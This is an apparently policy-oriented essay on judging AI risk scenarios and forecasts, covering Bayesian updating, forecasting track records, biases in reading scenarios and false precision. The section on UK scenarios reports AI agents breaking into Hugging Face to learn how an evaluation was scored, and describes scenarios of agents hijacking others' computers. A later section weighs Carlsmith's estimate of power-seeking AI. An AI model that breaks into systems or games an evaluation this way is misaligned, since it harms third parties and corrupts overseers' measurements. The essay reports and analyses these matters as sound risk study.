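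Even perfect records provide little evidence about how likely a rare disaster is. Suppose one model gives a national hospital outage a 2 per cent chance each year, another gives it 10 per cent, and ten years pass without one. The chance of ten years without an outage is 82 per cent if the lower figure is right (0.98¹⁰) and 35 per cent if the higher one is (0.9¹⁰), so the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only 2.3.

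### Testing one step

Even when nobody can test a whole pathway, the ministry may be able to test one step. It could ask 40 hospitals to restore their systems from backups on a quiet Sunday. If 14 fail, the failure rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 50. Putting 35 per cent into the model would raise its estimate of yearly harm from £10 million to £17.5 million. The monitoring service would then be worth buying even if attackers get in only 5 per cent of the time, since the estimated harm would still be £8.75 million.

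Jackson and colleagues recommend the same use of controlled trials, such as those that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They advise comparing a trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. Once analysts have adjusted the estimate to match the trial, they can no longer use that trial to test it.

A pathway can be wrong even if every step in it has passed. In the Sunday exercise, 40 hospitals take turns, so each has the contractor's full attention, but in a real attack three regions would call the contractor in the same hour.

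### Comparing several models

The workshop came close to agreeing that AI risk needs several models rather than one. Weather forecasters already combine models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to those that have predicted well:

combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Here *p* is each model's probability and *w* is its weight. If the ministry starts with equal weights for the 2 and 10 per cent models, the combined estimate is 6 per cent. After the ten quiet years, the weights become 0.70 and 0.30, and the estimate falls to 4.4 per cent. The ministry would have waited a decade to move its estimate by 1.6 percentage points, whereas weather forecasters get new results every day.

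For AI risks, it may be more useful to compare which safeguards the models favour than how much harm they predict. Suppose three models estimate the yearly harm at £5 million, £20 million and £60 million, but in all three, better backups prevent more harm than monitoring, and monitoring prevents more than staff training. A minister can fund backups first without knowing which total is right. If the models rank the safeguards differently, analysts can look for the assumption that causes the difference. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a source, such as the same nine experts, because one mistake could then affect all of them.

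### Signs that show which future is coming

A ministry can also choose signs in advance and track which scenario they support. A good sign is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. "AI gets better in 2027" is useless for the UK's June 2026 set because it fits all five scenarios. Even in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028.

A better sign would be criminals using freely available models to run hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Suppose this has a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for Open Frontier, and a 10 per cent chance if it is heading for Slow Burn. A minister who thought the two scenarios equally likely should raise the probability of Open Frontier to 86 per cent if the sign appears by then (0.6 ÷ 0.7) and lower it to 31 per cent if it doesn't (0.4 ÷ 1.3).

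Jackson and colleagues propose something similar for risk models. The people who maintain a model would list its assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. They would revise the model on fixed dates and also when something relevant happens, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system.

The first UK set of scenarios, which the Government Office for Science dated January 2024, gave "key turning points in 2025" for each scenario. Most of these turning points can now be compared with events, many of which the office records in its 2026 edition.

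| 2023 story | A turning point it gave for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | Large technology firms' capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 |
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a low-cost system in January, and China came to lead in open models |
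| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, so open-source developers turn to models that need less computing | Cheaper open models arrived without a war over chips |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems kept improving and became agents |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in AI design ends doubts about further progress | Developers made large gains by training models to reason before answering |

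By the end of 2025, a department could have set AI Disappoints aside and concluded that the world was combining parts of the Wild West and the Knife's Edge. This would have been a judgement, because GO-Science attached no numbers to these signs. For example, the Knife's Edge breakthrough was supposed to be in model architecture, and people could argue over whether a new training method counts. The June 2026 stories have an outlook to 2040 instead of a list of turning points, so departments will have to write their own list.

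### The UK scenarios against events

GO-Science's 2023 scenarios anticipated one kind of danger well. In the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects and hijack other people's data and computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. GO-Science had expected such behaviour in the late 2020s, but from systems built by open-source developers. A government that foresaw the behaviour but prepared by regulating only open models would not have covered this case.

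The set's lowest capability level for 2030 proved too low, because AI passed it more than three years early. At that level, AI would improve gradually and answer requests under human supervision, which GO-Science called "call and response". By June 2026, GO-Science was reporting that AI systems had developed from passive chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks with little human help.

In its new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science considerably raised the lowest level of AI capability. AI at that level writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. But even in 2030, it only supports scientific discovery and "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

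AI had arguably passed that limit before the set came out. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The same month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), a Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation with no human input.

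The middle level of the June set is meant to be well above the AI of 2026, but it is below that AI on breakthroughs, at least in mathematics. One defence is that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof whereas a new drug has to work in patients, and the set already has AI outperforming experts in fields where answers are easy to check. This is fair for drugs, but the lowest level gives software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of such fields, and mathematics is added only at the middle level.

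The range of scenarios was wide enough at the top, where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, since no system had done that by autumn 2026. It was too wide at the bottom, where it included a future that events had already ruled out. It was also too narrow in one respect, because a single capability score makes all abilities rise together. The description of the highest level lists "breakthrough insights" alongside learning from mistakes and coordinating with people, but AI produced breakthroughs in mathematics while it still failed half the time on software tasks that take a person 27 hours. AI could keep solving famous problems but never become reliable enough to run a hospital's computers. This now looks like a natural slow scenario, yet none of the five stories describes it. The OECD's variants, in which some abilities advance faster than others, come closer.

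A health minister can still use the Slow Burn scenario. Its assumptions that hospitals are cautious and defenders are capable don't depend on AI being bad at mathematics, so she could keep those parts and rewrite the paragraph on capability. She should be more suspicious of its other lower limits, though, because experts set the bottom of the range too low in both editions.

### How well have forecasters done?

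Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. On several benchmarks, including one in mathematics, AI reached scores that forecasters had thought very unlikely. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The crowd forecasts on the site Metaculus were among the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities closely matched how often the predicted events happened.

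The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest between superforecasters and specialists, provides a longer test. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The two groups were similarly accurate overall but seem to have differed on AI. A machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI results that occurred, and specialists 24.6 per cent. The gap is large, though how poor the figures are depends on how finely the questions divided the possible results.

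A more recent group did better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
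| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters' large underestimate of Cybench scores matters for hospitals because SaferAI uses that benchmark to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. Anyone who had put the forecast into SaferAI's models would have prepared for hackers who were less capable than the real ones. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting what companies would publish rather than how well AI could hack.

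The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue, partly because the figure in the survey was several months old. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, would still have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion. Both the forecasters and the *AI 2027* team expected public concern to grow far more than it did. Officials should therefore be wary of scenarios in which impressive AI quickly leads to mass protests.

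Some outcomes are weak tests of the forecasts. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI helps novices, but events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten, and a company can raise a rating as a precaution. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the middle of that year, detected no significant benefit to novices.

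### From next year to the end of the century

Half of the people in the AI Digest survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They were about as accurate on the questions for 2025 as those who expected it later, so the results can't show which group is right about the 2030s. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, of the *AI 2027* team, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects a wait of several decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards such machines. That kind of disagreement may explain the survey result, because two people could make identical forecasts of next year's scores and still differ by decades on when such machines will arrive.

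*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that tournament questions are specific, have a deadline and have answers that anyone can verify, unlike most of the situations governments face. A tournament question might be whether AI will score above 80 per cent on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, whereas a government would also need to judge whether hospitals will cope when it does, which involves staffing, contracts and panic.

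A short-run forecasting record is better evidence of a forecaster's bias than of their ability to predict distant events. If superforecasters keep underestimating progress on AI benchmarks, a minister has good reason to adjust their next benchmark forecast upwards. She has much less reason to adjust their estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100, because that risk also depends on what people do with AI and how well they control it.

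*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. A health ministry could add its own questions, such as whether two hospital regions will lose the use of their computers in the same week before the end of 2027. It would have the answer in time to correct its next set of scenarios.

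## How do scenarios distort judgement?

A scenario can pass every check before it reaches the health minister and still leave her with a worse sense of what is likely. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how stories and numbers sway people's estimates, mostly using students and questions unrelated to AI. They have found that added detail can make an unlikely story feel likely. Analysts who break a story into steps and multiply the probabilities can make the opposite mistake and get a figure that is far too low.

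### The wheel of fortune

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number or picture they saw first. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants saw a number chosen by spinning a wheel of fortune. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the number 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

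People also anchor on numbers they have worked out themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first version and 512 for the second, but the correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by much too little.

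Unlike a random number, a published figure on AI risk usually carries some information, so readers should move their estimates a little towards it. But they can't tell how much of that movement is learning and how much is anchoring, the pull of any starting number. *AI 2027* gives readers a starting year in its title, even if they think the date is wrong. SaferAI's experts started from baseline figures when they estimated how much AI adds to cybercrime, and they gave a best guess along with each range. Tversky and Kahneman thought that starting from a best guess helps to explain why people's ranges are usually too narrow. In most of the studies they reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but it fell outside them in about 30 per cent of cases.

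How an analyst asks for a probability can also change the answer. In one experiment, a group chose values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the true figure would have a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond each value. The true figures lay beyond those values 24 per cent of the time, which showed that the group was overconfident. A second group saw values of this kind for the same quantities and estimated how likely the true figure was to lie beyond each one. Their estimates averaged 34 per cent, which was too cautious because the correct figure was 26 per cent.

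### Imagining Jimmy Carter

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory then thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

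In a second experiment, according to Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic*, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for their own university's championship football team. Students who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game. But the two groups made similar predictions about the team's record for the season, so the effect depends on what people are asked to predict.

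Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it. If so, a minister who has just read about an outage that forces clinics back to paper records will tend to overrate its likelihood compared with that of a flood nobody has described to her. She may have underrated the outage before reading about it, because people tend to overlook dangers they find hard to imagine. Carroll's experiments show that imagining an event changes people's estimates of its likelihood, but they can't show whether those estimates become more accurate.

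### The invasion of Poland

A story in which two things happen can never be more probable than either of them alone. People who judge the combination to be likelier commit the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

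People seem much more likely to make this mistake when one detail could help cause the other. In another experiment, 58 per cent of 115 students thought that a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Risk pathways consist almost entirely of causes and effects, so they should invite the same mistake.

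The Istanbul result may not show an error, because each forecaster saw only one version and so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible route to a crisis that the others hadn't considered, which is what a scenario is supposed to provide. Their higher estimate could then have been the better one. This doesn't explain the heart attack result, though, because those students saw both statements side by side. The fallacy also isn't limited to these two results. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) charts its average size in 60 experimental conditions.

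### Ten likely steps

Suppose a storyline about the hospitals has ten steps, from the gang renting its agents to the third region running out of ambulances. Each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The reader agrees with each step as she comes to it and finishes with the feeling that the whole story is likely. Its probability is about 11 per cent:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

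An eleventh step would reduce the scenario's probability to below 9 per cent, but the story would probably feel more convincing if that step explained why the gang chose this contractor.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a study that shows the same weakness in bets on marbles. In two comparisons, most people chose the bet they were less likely to win. They preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which has a 48 per cent chance, to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the half-red bag to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance.

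A minister who reasons this way about her hospitals will overestimate the chance that an attack needing ten successes in a row will work. She will also underestimate the chance of an outage in a network where any one of ten weak points could cause one.

### Unpacking an event

"Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, yet people generally give the second a higher probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory on such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and weigh the support, *s*, that comes to mind for each one. The judged probability of description A rather than description B is:

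P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, which means listing its parts, usually brings more support to mind. Suppose a minister compares "a long hospital outage next year" with "no long outage", and she thinks of support worth 2 for an outage and 8 for none. She puts the chance of an outage at 20 per cent (2 ÷ 10). An adviser then unpacks the outage into ransomware, a botched update, a power failure and any other cause, which doubles its support to 4. Her estimate rises to 33 per cent (4 ÷ 12), although she has learned nothing about how often any of these happen.

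If the adviser had instead unpacked "no long outage" into possibilities such as the gang choosing a bank, the monitoring catching the intrusion or the backups working, support for "no long outage" might have risen from 8 to 12. Her estimate would then have fallen to 14 per cent (2 ÷ 14). Most risk scenarios unpack only the harm. A set in which every story ends badly can therefore lead readers to overrate harm in general, even if each story is fair.

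A known exception is that people judge an event less likely when an experimenter splits its description into one unlikely example and everything else. "An outage caused by a solar storm or by anything else" can seem less likely than "an outage". A writer who picks an exotic example to make a risk vivid may persuade readers that the whole category is far-fetched.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A natural response to the conjunction fallacy is to write down a scenario's steps and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each premise below would be true by 2070, given that the earlier ones were true.

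| Premise | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
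| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Someone who splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them can get a tiny probability for something that may be quite likely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways his own estimate could go wrong like this.

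When people estimate how likely a premise is, they may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, just as SaferAI's experts might picture an average gang at every step of an attack. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, companies and governments have shown that they are bad at controlling it, which should raise the estimate for the next premise.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. An analyst who never goes above 90 per cent would give a scenario with ten certain steps a probability of at most 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), and could make it look even less likely by splitting the steps further.

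The conclusion can also come true in other ways. If the hospitals could suffer the same outage in five unrelated ways, each with an 11 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 44 per cent. Carlsmith accepts this point and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

He tried to guard against the other two errors by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also come to about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. When he entered low and high values for the six premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Modest changes can produce such a rise, since raising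 each of the first five numbers by 15 per cent, so that 40 becomes 46, doubles the result.

Carlsmith replies to critics of multiplying probabilities that a single direct guess can hide how many things have to happen. He is right, since some events do need a long chain of conditions. A ministry could make both kinds of estimate. If the probabilities of the steps multiply to 1 per cent but the same experts directly estimate the outcome at 10 per cent, the analysts can look for a missing route or a step that the experts judged in isolation from the others.

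### When Canada broke up too often

For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts to forecast events. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When experts judged only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then asked them to judge many separate scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, the state of the economy and the level of bitterness. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, as support theory predicts.

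The exercise distorted the judgement of the better forecasters most. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but their scenario probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. They could easily imagine almost any of the scenarios happening.

Scaling the probabilities back until they add up to 100 per cent doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 20 per cent chance of breaking up and an 80 per cent chance of staying together. She then thinks of four routes to a break-up and gives each 15 per cent, but leaves the chance of staying together at 80, so her total is 140 per cent. After scaling, the chance of a break-up is 43 per cent (60 ÷ 140), more than twice her original estimate. In Tetlock's exercise, the foxes' adjusted forecasts were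 only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker was more hopeful. In the 1990s he argued that planners can use one bias to counter another. Managers are usually too sure of what will happen, and a vivid scenario makes a neglected outcome feel more likely, so reading several scenarios should widen their range of expectations. This makes sense for people whose 98 per cent ranges miss the truth 30 per cent of the time. But planners can't know how vivid a scenario a reader needs, and Tetlock's results suggest that scenarios can fail to open the minds of the people who most need it. According to Collins, this happened with the hedgehogs.

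Stories can help people think of more kinds of harm. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without a story, most answers concerned worse health, loss of services or privacy. By the study's measure of variety, these answers were as diverse as if spread evenly over five types, compared with about eight for people who had only a story and 13 for those who also took part in an interactive discussion. A longer list of harms is useful to a ministry, provided that nobody takes it as evidence that harm is more likely.

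### A 45-minute lesson

The best test of scenario thinking against real events comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training took about as long and taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

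Forecasters received Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect accuracy to 2. Someone who always answers 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. These are average scores from the first year, for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of a question:

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
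| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both. The gains were small, and by the last week teams with scenario training were slightly less accurate than untrained teams. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training.

Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The scenario course warned people about incoherent stories, about expecting too much change, and about giving a complete list of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, as the experts in the Canada exercise did. So the tournament results can't show whether people gained from imagining more futures or from the warnings. The tournament questions also stayed open for about three months on average, while most AI scenarios look much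 further ahead.

### The number and the story

Scenario documents often put a story next to a probability. In 2009 Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters studied how members of the public read such forecasts. Less numerate readers relied more on the narrative evidence and less on the stated probability than more numerate readers did.

Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) found in *The narrative bias revisited* that the influence of stories also depends on how people are asked to judge a risk. They told 277 German students that a vaccine against an invented disease had either a 5 or a 40 per cent chance of side effects. The students then read 20 personal accounts, of which either one or eight reported side effects. When students estimated the probability of side effects as a percentage, the statistic had over five times as much influence as the stories (standardised effects of 0.81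 and 0.15). When they rated how risky the vaccine was, the stories had more influence than the statistic (0.43 and 0.29).

The rating of riskiness was also the best predictor of whether students intended to have the vaccine. A minister could therefore quote a scenario's probability correctly and still base her decision on its story. Being good with numbers may not prevent this, because the stories had less effect on more numerate students' percentage estimates but no less effect on their sense of risk.

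### Writing yourself into the scenario

AI can now tailor a scenario to each reader. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which a risk has come true for them, and suggests continuations as they type. The researchers tested it on American adults recruited online, with 1,007 people in an experiment on cuts to science funding and 894 in one on cyberattacks against satellites. Some participants wrote about the risk with the machine for six or seven minutes. Others either read an ordinary story written by experts or used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

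| Effect of the As-If Machine, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 is fairly large. It means that the average person who used the machine supported satellite security more strongly than about 70 per cent of those who read the expert story, an ordinary scenario from a NATO workshop. Subtracting the figures gives a rough estimate that the expert story, compared with unrelated writing, made the risk feel closer by about 0.5 standard deviations but raised policy support by only about 0.13.

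Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that attitudes to satellites moved more than attitudes to science funding because people had less settled views about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If the researchers are right, ministers should be most careful with vivid scenarios on subjects that are new to them, which for many would include AI agents.

In these experiments, the researchers didn't ask people how probable the risk was, and they measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so a change in people's attitudes doesn't prove that their judgement was distorted or that the change lasted. Some participants learned something true, as about a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite version were about noticing how much of everyday life, including card payments, depends on satellites. But the researchers warn that the same technique could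 make an invented risk feel close. Detail also put some people off, and 29 of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite version were that the story was implausible.

Scenarios may have less effect on AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned 111 of them one of four readings, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings shifted beliefs by a statistically significant amount. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The result is weak, though, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a sizeable effect could go undetected in groups that small.

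### Do stories of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often say that extinction scenarios distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

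The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people rated those harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

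This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers worry less about one risk when they worry more about another. But a minister has limited money and staff, so she could remain just as concerned about biased hospital software and still move its budget to a more dramatic risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how these narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

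### What reduces the errors

None of these experiments was designed to test ministers or civil servants. The forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's experts come closest, and both groups made these errors. Officials might do better than students because they can take days over a decision and have colleagues who disagree with them, but having careers and policies to defend might make their judgement worse.

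The simplest remedy to have worked in an experiment is to ask for numbers of cases instead of percentages. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the error rate fell to 25 per cent, and to 11 per cent among those who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A ministry could ask its experts to picture 100 attacks on a regional hospital network and estimate in how many the gang gets in, and in how many of those the backups fail. Counting the attacks makes it much harder to end up with more backup failures than break-ins.

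Probability training is the remedy best supported by evidence from real forecasts, although the trainees were volunteers with degrees, most of them American men. Charts are less certain to help. Earlier research found that pictures made up of 100 small figures reduce the influence of stories, but when Betsch and colleagues used such pictures, the stories still dominated their students' sense of risk.

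Support theory suggests another precaution. Scenario writers could describe how the harm might fail to happen in as much detail as the harm itself, which would add about a page. For the hospitals, that page would cover cases where the gang gives up and cases where a night-shift technician notices the intrusion. Experiments have shown that people judge an event less likely when the alternatives to it are described in detail, but no one has yet tested whether this makes ministers' estimates more accurate.

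## When is a number falsely precise?

Suppose a health minister asks how likely it is that an AI-assisted attack will close a regional hospital network for more than a week in any given year. Her analysts expect three serious attempts a year and think each has a 3.5 per cent chance of getting in. In tests, the backups then fail 35 per cent of the time. The analysts calculate 3 × 0.035 × 0.35 = 0.03675 and report 3.7 per cent in their brief. (All the numbers are invented.) But the 3.5 per cent came from experts who thought anything from 1 to 10 per cent was plausible, so the answer could be anywhere from about 1 to about 10 per cent.

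Someone who calls the 3.7 falsely precise might mean that the decimal place is silly, that the true chance could be far from 3.7, or that the evidence is poor. A brief can fix one of these faults and leave the others. Here is the same estimate in four forms:

| Form | What the minister reads | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 3.7 per cent | how far out it could be, and what it rests on |
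| Range | 1 to 10 per cent | the best guess, and what it rests on |
| Verbal term | very unlikely | what number the analysts had in mind, and what it rests on |
| Range with confidence rating | 1 to 10 per cent; low confidence, because the figure for break-ins is a guess | the best guess |

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. One can be high when the other is low. Hong and colleagues ran a careful laboratory trial with novices, but their results left open whether AI helped at all. The estimates from SaferAI's five simulated experts were close together, but one AI model produced them all.

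Rounding a probability doesn't correct for overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman on about 1,900 officials from NATO allies and partner countries. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 60 per cent of the time.

A range without a best guess can change a decision by accident. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack is above 5 per cent. A minister who reads "3.7 per cent" will turn it down. If she reads "1 to 10 per cent", she may take the midpoint, 5.5, and buy it, although the analysts' best guess hasn't changed. The analysts can avoid this by writing "about 4 per cent, plausibly 1 to 10", which also lets her see that a better figure for break-ins could change her decision.

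Readers may take a "low confidence" rating to mean that an event is unlikely. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that many foreign policy analysts also seem to confuse confidence with probability. A fair coin has only a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but most people would be highly confident in that figure. Giving the reason for a confidence rating makes this confusion less likely.

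### What rounding throws away

A leading textbook on intelligence analysis raises the question of whether anything but the analyst's conviction separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance. If nothing else does, calling both "likely" should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from the same series of tournaments used to test scenario training.

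The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a coarser band and scored it again. With three bands, for example, 70 and 95 per cent both become 83.3 per cent. The table shows how much rounding increased the average error, measured by the Brier score.

| Bands | What they imitate | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | verbs such as "we judge" | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
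| 3 | low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 7, equal | a scale of seven terms | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| 7, narrower near 0 and 100 | the official US terms of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their errors were already tiny. If someone gives a 2 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With two bands, the 2 per cent becomes 25 per cent and the squared error becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as large.

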